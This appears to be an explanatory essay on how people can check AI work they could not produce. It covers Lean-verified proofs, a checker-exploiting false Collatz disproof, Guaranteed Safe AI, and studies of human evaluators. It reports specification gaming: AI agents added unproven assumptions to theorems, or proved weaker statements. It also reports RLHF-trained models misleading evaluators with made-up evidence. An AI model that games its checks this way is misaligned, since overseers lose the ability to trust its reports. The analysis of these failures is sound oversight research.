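In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) replies that Yudkowsky is probably wrong and clearly overconfident on this point. He writes that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." He also disagrees that everything depends on one decisive plan, because AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by contributing to alignment research. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike also argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including alignment research.

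Christiano says he is mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them, and he doesn't claim that people can check everything. A footnote in the same post lists problems he takes seriously, including harmful actions whose effects no human could recognise for many years. By then, he adds, the world may be too complex for people to judge whether those effects are good or bad.

Wentworth disagrees, drawing on his experience with consumer products. He expects that if he researched his keyboard, water bottle or fridge in depth, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in some way he had never thought to check. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice. He expects that alignment research delegated to AI will likewise be bad in ways that matter but that nobody knew to look for.

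One of his examples is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows indoor air out of the house, so warm air leaks in to replace it. A buyer who stands in front of the machine feels cold air and may never discover the problem. The medieval household in Yudkowsky's thought experiment could make the same mistake, even though it can tell that the room is getting cooler.

One reader says he has had the opposite experience, and that when he looks into popular products he mostly finds clever features he hadn't noticed. Neither reports a systematic count. Wentworth says the question could be tested, but only through in-depth research on many products.

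Christiano and Wentworth disagree partly because they ask different questions. Christiano compares how hard it is to check a solution with how hard it is to find one, while Wentworth asks whether people check well enough to get what they want. Suppose a fridge takes 10,000 hours to design, an expert could find its main defect in 100 hours, and a buyer spends one hour choosing. Checking is then 100 times faster than designing, as Christiano would expect, but the buyer still misses the defect.

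The other disagreement is about how many problems an overseer can safely miss. In the comments on the halting post, Wentworth argues that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He thinks almost nobody would feel competent to review if the penalty for missing one were death. A reader replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to deter it.

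Suppose an overseer has a 90% chance of catching each harmful proposal, independent of the others. The chance that she misses at least one in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A software company that can undo a bad change might accept that and improve its process after each failure. If one miss could do irreversible damage, a 90% catch rate is far too low, even if checking each proposal takes a thousandth of the effort of writing it.

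Christiano's claim therefore fits most of the discoveries described so far, where people could run a test or read a proof and a wrong answer did little harm. Wentworth is right that it doesn't hold in general. In his example of a product built without repeated trials, each of 100 essential parts has a 99% chance of being right. The product then has only a 37% chance of working, and a failed launch may not reveal which worker made the mistake.

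### Sorting outputs by their certificates

An overseer can apply this to a new output by asking what certificate comes with it. Some outputs, such as the Jacobian counterexample and the courier's route, have a short certificate that a person can read. So does AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices, since anyone can multiply out the formulas and compare the result with the ordinary product. For these outputs, it hardly matters how the system found the answer, or even whether the system is trustworthy.

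Other outputs have a certificate so long that only a machine can read it. Alpöge's original code for the Riemann hypothesis had 17.4 million lines, which would take a person about five and a half years to read nonstop at ten seconds per line. A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step, but people still have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. A certificate can also become more readable over time. For example, Maksym Radziwiłł reportedly summarised the quasi-Riemann proof in half a page.

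Many outputs have no certificate, such as a diet meant to prevent disease in old age, a program meant to contain no hidden flaw, or advice about which school will make a child happier at forty. The overseer can still test such an output, ask another AI system to look for faults, or rely on what she knows about the system that produced it. The output is uncheckable only if none of these methods can establish whether it is correct or safe.

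Some claims about a product are easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure the efficiency of the radio amplifiers from the University of Southern California, but if the manufacturer also claims that an amplifier will never fail in a car, no bench test can confirm that.

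## Can a machine-checked proof replace human understanding?

A machine-checked proof lets people confirm a result even when they can't follow the proof and don't trust the system that produced it. They still have to check that it proves the right claim, and most outputs that worry overseers are not theorems.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical statements and their proofs. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that computer code is correct. Mathematicians later adopted it and built a shared library called Mathlib, which held more than 270,000 theorems by May 2026. De Moura says in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians most love being able to work with people they have never met. They can use a stranger's theorem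 because Lean has already checked it.

*Lean* (de Moura, 2026) uses a simple example in a demonstration, a formula behind Gauss's sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. In this formula, twice the sum of the numbers from 1 to n equals n(n + 1).

1. The author defines the sum and states the formula in Lean's language.
2. The author, or an AI system, writes instructions called tactics. One of them tells Lean to use induction, which means proving the formula for n = 0 and then proving that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Others do the algebra. Going from n to n + 1 adds 2(n + 1) to the doubled sum, and n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2), as the formula requires.
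3. The tactics, which are themselves programs, turn these instructions into a complete proof in which every step uses one of Lean's basic rules.
4. A small program called the kernel checks the complete proof against those rules and rejects it if any step fails.

The code that writes the proof can be enormous and full of mistakes. If a tactic has a bug or a language model writes nonsense, the kernel should reject the result, as it does when de Moura asks it to accept that reversing the list 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 2, 3. Someone who wants to rely on the formula therefore has to trust only the kernel and the statement written in the first step. (Lean also lets authors mark a missing step with the word "sorry" or add assumptions of their own, so a careful reviewer checks for both.)

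Mathematicians had used this kind of check before, on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Hales announced the proof in 1998. It relied on a huge amount of computer calculation, and after years of work the referees said they were 99% certain of it but could not check everything. Hales then led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014, using two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. But Hales understood his own argument, and his team formalised a proof that people had already written, whereas in the case of the Riemann hypothesis the formal proof came first.

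### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted on his website a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, nearly eight times the length of Mathlib. He published no written proof because a full one would be unreadable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof length of 250,000 pages often given in news reports is unreliable, since IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge apologised for a joke about it.

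Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the arithmetic of whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers themselves. In an account reported by Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and Claude calculated how many the argument needed. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

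The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib finished checking the proof in about a day, though on the day of the release Hindustan Times had expected the review to take weeks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses "full confidence" in the proof and gives four reasons.

1. **The statement is correct.** Mathlib has its own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory have vetted. It takes only a few lines, so a person can read it, although it depends on Mathlib's definition of Riemann's function. This check rules out a proof of some easier claim that people have mistaken for the hypothesis.
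2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built the whole library on their own computers without errors, and all of them got the same raw proof out of it. This rules out missing files and a result that appears only on the author's machine.
3. **The code proves that statement.** A library of 17 million lines could redefine a term somewhere, so that its final theorem looked like the Riemann hypothesis but meant something else. To rule this out, the reviewers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
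4. **The proof is valid.** The reviewers ran the raw proof through Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers in different programming languages. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is itself sound.

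Building a Lean library also runs code that its author wrote, and malicious code could interfere with the checker. The reviewers avoided this risk by exporting the proof as plain data and checking that instead.

It is now very hard to see how the Riemann hypothesis could be false. But the statement of 21 November certifies only the original hypothesis, which concerns one function. In his note, Alpöge also claims the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a whole family of related functions. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that several teams have checked his work, and that the team that shortened his code called it correct. That team works at Anthropic, as Alpöge does. This would be a serious weakness in an ordinary review, but it matters much less here because anyone who doubts the team can run the checkers.

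The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by 2 December whether to pay Alpöge the $1 million it offers for a solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. IBTimes Australia reports that any award will have to wait until formal verification is complete, so the institute evidently does not think the Lean communities' statement completes the process.

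### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

Alpöge released code without a paper, but OpenAI released both in September 2026, when it announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Another of the institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, or "blow up". OpenAI said its AI agents had proved that a smooth flow can blow up in a version of the problem where an outside force acts on the fluid.

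The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the Navier–Stokes proof a milestone, but said only that a major open problem "may" have been resolved. Researchers still have less confidence in it than in the Riemann proof, according to BBC reporting in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

Lean can accept a translation of a written proof even when the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a short proof into Lean. The theorem, which is true, was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model replaced this with the correct factorisation,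 (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a Lean proof that compiled. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's release. One step in the paper bounds the derivatives (rates of change) of one function using the derivatives of another. The paper claims that this takes four more derivatives of the second function than of the first. The Lean version uses five, which makes its result weaker, and its proof sums a different series. In another step, about the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

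Bastounis and his co-authors accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. A weaker intermediate step can still be strong enough for the final result. The functions in this theorem can be differentiated any number of times, so the proof may work whether it needs four extra derivatives or five. But a mathematician who takes the four-derivative bound from the paper and uses it elsewhere would be relying on something Lean has not checked. Anyone who receives a machine-checked result with a readable summary faces the same risk, because the check covers the formal proof and the summary may describe a different argument.

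Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical writing into Lean faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops. Like Rice's theorem, this applies to a procedure that would have to work for every possible text, so it doesn't show how often a good translator gets an ordinary paper wrong. Their examples are better evidence on that, but they chose them to illustrate the problem, so we can't infer an error rate from them either.

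### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

A mismatch in the final statement is more serious, because then the theorem may be the wrong one. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, since experts had already agreed on how to write it in Lean. Verifying something new usually requires writing a new statement, and an AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can make its task easier by changing the statement.

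Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, gave AI agents written proofs to formalize in Lean. The proofs were about numerical methods, such as the approximations engineers use to simulate heat or fluid flow. Without explicit instructions, Claude aimed only to produce code that compiled. When it couldn't prove an inequality, it sometimes added the inequality to the theorem as an assumption. This is specification gaming. Lean correctly verified that the conclusion followed from the assumptions, but the conclusion was supposed to hold without the added one.

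The researchers then told the agents that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", meaning they should leave a gap visible when they couldn't fill it. This helped only partly. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed to prove a theorem about functions of several variables, it proved the one-variable version instead. After the researchers reminded it of the instruction, it restored the full statement and left the proof as a sorry. Aristotle, an AI system that specialises in formal proofs, filled that gap within 12 minutes.

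In another case, Claude stated a theorem for complex numbers that should have been about real numbers, because the relevant part of Mathlib uses complex numbers. A person noticed and asked about it. Tekriwal and colleagues conclude that the agents are good at filling in proofs once an expert has fixed the definitions and assumptions, but unreliable at choosing these themselves.

De Moura agrees that a person still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches what they meant. That is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it is not always easy. GenProg's broken sorting program, which always returned an empty list, would have satisfied a theorem stating only that its output is in order. A reader would have to notice that the theorem doesn't also require the output to contain the original items.

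### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Even if the statement is right, the checker can be wrong. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no gaps marked "sorry", and Lean accepted it. The proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Since any statement follows from a contradiction, the bug could have made the kernel accept any theorem. According to de Moura's account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers proposed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. They released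 a corrected version the same day.

The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. That version had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's maintainers had just fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report. Another checker had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied the relevant part of the design.

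Suppose two checkers each accept one invalid proof in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. Only one invalid proof in a million would then pass both. But this calculation assumes that nobody is searching for an invalid proof that passes both. A search that used the two checkers to evaluate proofs would keep any such proof it found, and Kumar's example shows that they can exist. Terence Tao, quoted by de Moura, similarly says that a proof assistant must have no backdoors, because reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors".

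*The Lean Language Reference* (Lean FRO, 2026) advises anyone who might receive a malicious proof to keep both Lean and the independent checker up to date. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, also promised more testing and more independent checkers. People have found more bugs in the kernel since then. Lean FRO records that nanoda, an independent checker, accepted a bogus proof that exploited one of them, and that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found another using the company's internal models.

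Reviewers had learned from this by the time Alpöge released his proof in November. They used many checkers, including the two that have been formally proven correct, which protects better than adding another program that might have a bug. They also had less reason to suspect a trick, because Alpöge had named the theorem in advance, explained where the argument came from and given others the code to examine. Someone who received a proof from an AI system that might deceive them would have only the code for reassurance.

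### Is a correct proof enough?

A mathematician who follows every line of a proof should normally also learn why the theorem is true, as Alex Kontorovich explains in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean, however, can check a proof without anyone understanding it. Asked whether he understands the Riemann proof, Kontorovich says "not yet", although he thinks there is a very good chance that a proof that satisfies the computer will satisfy him too.

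The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede think mathematics loses something essential through this separation. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that people should be able to grasp a proof, share it and gain insight from it. They point out that proof has had a special status because a reader can, in principle, check the argument herself rather than take anyone's word for it.

A formal proof doesn't clearly do worse on that last point. Someone who doubts the Riemann proof can download the code and run several checkers at home, without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or the joint statement. She does have to trust the checkers, whereas the reader of an ordinary proof relies on her own reasoning. But that reasoning is fallible too, and De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that written proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, and that mathematicians rely on one another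 for tools from fields they don't know well.

Their case is stronger on insight. Mathematicians use a proof to see whether its method works on other problems, and they can't do that if they know only that a program accepted it. James Maynard of Oxford told the BBC he was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that nobody fully understands it yet. Eugenia Cheng, in The Observer, compares the proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which would be a great achievement but not mountaineering.

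Whether a machine-checked proof is enough without human understanding depends on what someone needs the proof for. Many theorems in number theory, and some in computing, assume that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. For example, Gary Miller published a method in 1976 for quickly testing whether a large number is prime, and it never gives a wrong answer if the hypothesis holds. A programmer who uses this method needs to know that the hypothesis is true but doesn't need to understand why.

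A formal proof can also help people understand an argument later. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of one of his theorems because he still had "some small lingering doubts" about it. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the theorem with only minor corrections. According to de Moura, the team also simplified the argument without fully understanding it, and Scholze said Lean had helped people find their way through "the thick jungle that this proof is".

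People can simplify a proof this way because Lean immediately reports an error if they remove something the argument needs. The team that shortened the Riemann code would have had the same feedback. Understanding may still take years. Bridson expects the route from the announcement to real understanding to be "long and difficult", though Maksym Radziwiłł's half-page summary of the quasi-Riemann proof shows that it can be quicker.

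Some mathematical judgements don't come with a proof. Tao says that when AI systems suggest strategies and conjectures, people still need human experts and "the test of time" to decide which are plausible. De Moura replies that Lean automates the validation. That is true once there is a proof to check, but Lean can't assess whether a conjecture is worth a year of someone's work.

The loss of understanding, then, is a smaller problem for most overseers than for mathematicians. An overseer usually wants to know whether a claim is true before acting on it. If the claim is a precise theorem, she can learn this from a machine-checked proof even if the argument is unintelligible.

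### Verified software

Outside mathematics, machine-checked proof is easiest to use on software, because a program follows exact rules and people can prove theorems about it. Early in 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training for theorem proving took zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, and rewrote it in Lean. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved that it was correct "for every possible input", as de Moura puts it.

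The main theorem is that compressing a file of less than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original file. There are more than 2^8,000,000,000 such files, far too many to test, but the proof covers them all without anyone having to follow it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller, though. A program that left every file unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the program did not compress itself, such as one supplied by an attacker. Someone who looked for bugs in the new version found two, both outside what the proof covered. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the ordinary C++ code that Lean programs need in order to run.

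The proof also applies only to the Lean version, not to the C code that most people use. Engineers deal with this gap in different ways. Amazon uses a language called Cedar to write rules about who may access what. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, about a tenth of the size of the real program, and proved that the model denies any request that a rule forbids. Every night they run about 100 million random tests to check that the real program behaves like the model. Microsoft instead translates its encryption code automatically into Lean, which lets its engineers prove theorems about the code they wrote but requires them to trust the translator as well.

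AI could make such proofs practical for ordinary software. Ilya Sergey and an AI assistant took 27 working days to write 39,000 lines of Lean about a safety checker for financial programs. He estimates the work would have taken five or six months without AI. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) has AI agents study existing code, write the specifications and prove them, with almost no human work. On three projects, the agents produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

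A bug report is useful whoever wrote the specification, because an engineer can check whether the bug is real. The theorems are harder to use, because an engineer who wants to know whether the autopilot is safe has to read all 1,200 and decide whether they cover everything that matters. That is a substantial job, and if nobody does it, the number of theorems is weak evidence of safety.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

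An engineer can prove that a drone's autopilot software never commands a motor to exceed its maximum power. But a crash is a physical event, so to prove that the drone won't hit anyone, the engineer would also need a mathematical description of wind, sensors, batteries and people.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose to do this for AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts.

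1. A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain the effects are.
2. A **safety specification** says which effects are acceptable.
3. A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the drone, the world model might allow any wind up to 15 metres per second, and the specification might require the drone to stay at least five metres from people. The verifier would look for a proof that the autopilot keeps that distance in every wind the model allows. The engineers would rely on this proof, so the autopilot could be a large neural network that nobody understands.

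The obvious objection is that nobody can write the first two parts, the world model and the specification, for the situations that matter most. A gust of 20 metres per second falls outside the drone's world model, so the proof does not apply to it. An AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company would need a model of human bodies or of an economy, and nobody has a complete and reliable one. The specification is no easier to write, because "do not harm anyone" is not a mathematical statement and any precise replacement will leave something out. Even with a flawless proof that it met its specification, the fusion reactor's controller would still have strained the machine, because the engineers forgot to specify that the coils needed protection.

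The proposal's supporters can reply that the world model does not have to be complete. Where people don't know the details, it can use ranges and probabilities, as long as these are broad enough to cover what really happens. An engineer can also build in a monitor that detects when conditions leave the assumed range. If the wind rises above 15 metres per second, for instance, a simple backup program takes over and lands the drone. AI systems can help write the models and specifications, which people then review. Developers can begin in areas where they know what safety means, instead of trying to define it for the whole world at once.

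This reply works well for the drone, because engineers already know a good deal about wind and collisions and can test the model against real flights. It works less well for a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. The main danger there is an effect the model leaves out. A monitor might detect that effect only years later, and there may be no simple backup that undoes the damage.

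Where the approach works, the overseer no longer has to understand the system's solution. She still has to judge whether the world model is realistic and whether the specification covers what people care about, because the proof doesn't establish either. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, is now involved in a more limited project that aims to verify the messaging app Signal in Lean. Its developers can specify exactly what the encryption must do, but they can't prove that the recipient of a message will keep it secret.

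## How well do people check work they could not have produced?

Most AI outputs don't come with a machine-checked proof, so someone has to decide whether to accept them. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people do this with little or no help. The results are fairly discouraging, even though most concern tasks people can do themselves, such as reading and coding.

### Answers trained to win approval

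Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's ratings scores the answers. A wrong answer that looks right to people therefore earns as much reward as a correct one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 hired evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had a copy of the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an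 output came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
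| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators' error rate, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The evaluators also approved more outputs overall after RLHF, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first column, they did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they weren't trying less hard.

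After RLHF, the reading model backed its wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while a program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the same set but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. This is specification gaming with a person as the evaluator, like the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object.

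### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs probably caused much of the effect. During training, the code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The model could therefore still learn to write convincing answers, but had little chance to learn to write correct ones.

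The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, gave it the full passages and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, instead of staying flat or falling while the reward increased. The critics didn't fully isolate the cause. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though the original problem didn't return. They also didn't test the other reading set-up or repeat the study with human evaluators.

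In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team says that popular training software often shortens inputs. The team deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long article.

The critique seriously weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. But real people who judged the outputs still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers with the passage in front of them. The flawed set-up also resembles the case that worries overseers, in which people train a system on problems they can't check and so can only reward answers for sounding right.

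Other work also suggests that people respond to how an answer sounds. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while vague wording, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common. Those figures cover only the answers' ratings and wording, so they don't show whether a careful reader would have caught the problems.

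### When a person and an AI system decide together

An overseer usually has her own idea of the right answer, so researchers also ask whether combining her judgement with the system's works better than using either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It reported the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

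People working with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks in the analysis came from the same research team and used the same interface and participant pool, and a system that was right 73% of the time.

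- People who looked for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, and 69% with the system's help. They would have done better to accept all its answers.
- People who classified images of birds were right 81% of the time alone, and 90% with the system's help.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust an AI system and when to trust themselves. If so, the further a system surpasses people at a task, the worse they will be at deciding when to trust it.

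These results don't contradict Paul Christiano's claim that, in research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A hotel review contains no proof of whether it is fake, so the participants had to solve the same problem as the system. The experiments are a better guide to outputs that lack such proof than to a formula anyone can verify by substituting numbers.

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely new studies. Across 171 comparisons, humans and AI together again performed worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the studies, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. The results also vary enormously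 between studies, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular job.

The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the papers behind the 2024 analysis and finds that in most of them, participants weren't told afterwards whether they had been right. Where they were told, the combined results of people and AI were somewhat better. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. The reanalysis compares different experiments, so it can't establish that feedback caused the difference, but it makes sense that people need to see a system's mistakes to learn when to doubt it. An overseer may have to wait years to find out whether a diet or a climate plan worked.

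### Should the overseer overrule a better system?

An overseer who overrules a better system will often replace right answers with wrong ones, as the participants did with the hotel reviews. But if she never overrules it, she adds nothing to its accuracy, even if the law requires her to be there.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. An overseer reverses a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Their combined accuracy is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c, which is higher than a only if (1 − a)c is greater than af.

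An overseer who corrects half of a system's mistakes and wrongly reverses 2% of its right answers will raise the accuracy of a 73% system to 85%. With a 99% system, the same overseer lowers accuracy to 97.5%, because the system makes so few mistakes that she reverses more right answers than she corrects wrong ones. She starts to do more harm than good once the system's accuracy passes about 96%, even though her judgement hasn't got any worse.

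Accuracy isn't always the right measure, though. Suppose the system proposes 10,000 plans, of which 9,900 are good and 100 are harmful. The same overseer would stop 50 harmful plans and reject 198 good ones. If carrying out a harmful plan does 100 times as much damage as losing a good one, her review is well worth having. It is much harder to justify when rejecting a good answer does as much damage as accepting a bad one, as it might when a patient is refused the right treatment.

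An overseer can also judge a system's work better by using information the system lacks. The physicists who rejected the fusion reactor's controller knew the reactor's limits, even though they were no better than the controller at controlling plasma. A test or another AI system that points out faults could similarly help an overseer catch more mistakes without rejecting more good answers.

Another option is to give people and AI the parts of a task each does best, instead of having both decide everything. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis tried this with a fixed division of labour. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work, though that analysis was exploratory too.

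### Automation bias and lost skill

The formula treats the overseer's ability as fixed, but working with a machine can change it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence that should raise doubt. For example, a pilot may follow a faulty prompt from a flight computer even though the cockpit instruments contradict it. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, says that pilots in simulator studies made errors in about 55% of such situations. That figure is second-hand, so it is only a rough indication.

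Accepting a machine's answer is sensible when the machine is nearly always right and nothing looks wrong, so acceptance isn't always automation bias. But seeing the machine be right so often also gives people less reason to look for errors.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this problem with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. An agent that keeps asking for permission can cause "approval fatigue", where users stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Wen's evaluators made the same assumption about code that passed tests they had written themselves.

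The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, which leaves the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most. For example, if a machine runs a chemical plant without trouble for three years and then hands over control in an emergency, the operator has to handle the emergency after three years without running the plant.

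Medicine provides some evidence that this can happen with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their four centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4%). If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about one of every 17 patients examined after the introduction, the doctors missed adenomas where they would previously have found at least one.

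But the study was not randomized, so differences in season or the mix of cases could explain part of the drop. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in procedures without it.

It is too early to conclude that regular use of AI generally makes experts worse, because some studies point the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a "reassuring signal" in work by Okumura and colleagues. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*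 notes that evidence on the question is still scarce.

Lost skill is only part of the problem with solutions people could not have produced, since nobody ever had the skill to draw the pixel patterns in machine-designed radio chips. But engineers could lose related knowledge, such as a feel for how much heat an amplifier can take, which they would need to notice a danger the specification had left out.

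### Too much to review

Even a skilled and attentive overseer can run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its programmers' output with AI. The study measures output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before someone merges them. Its data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

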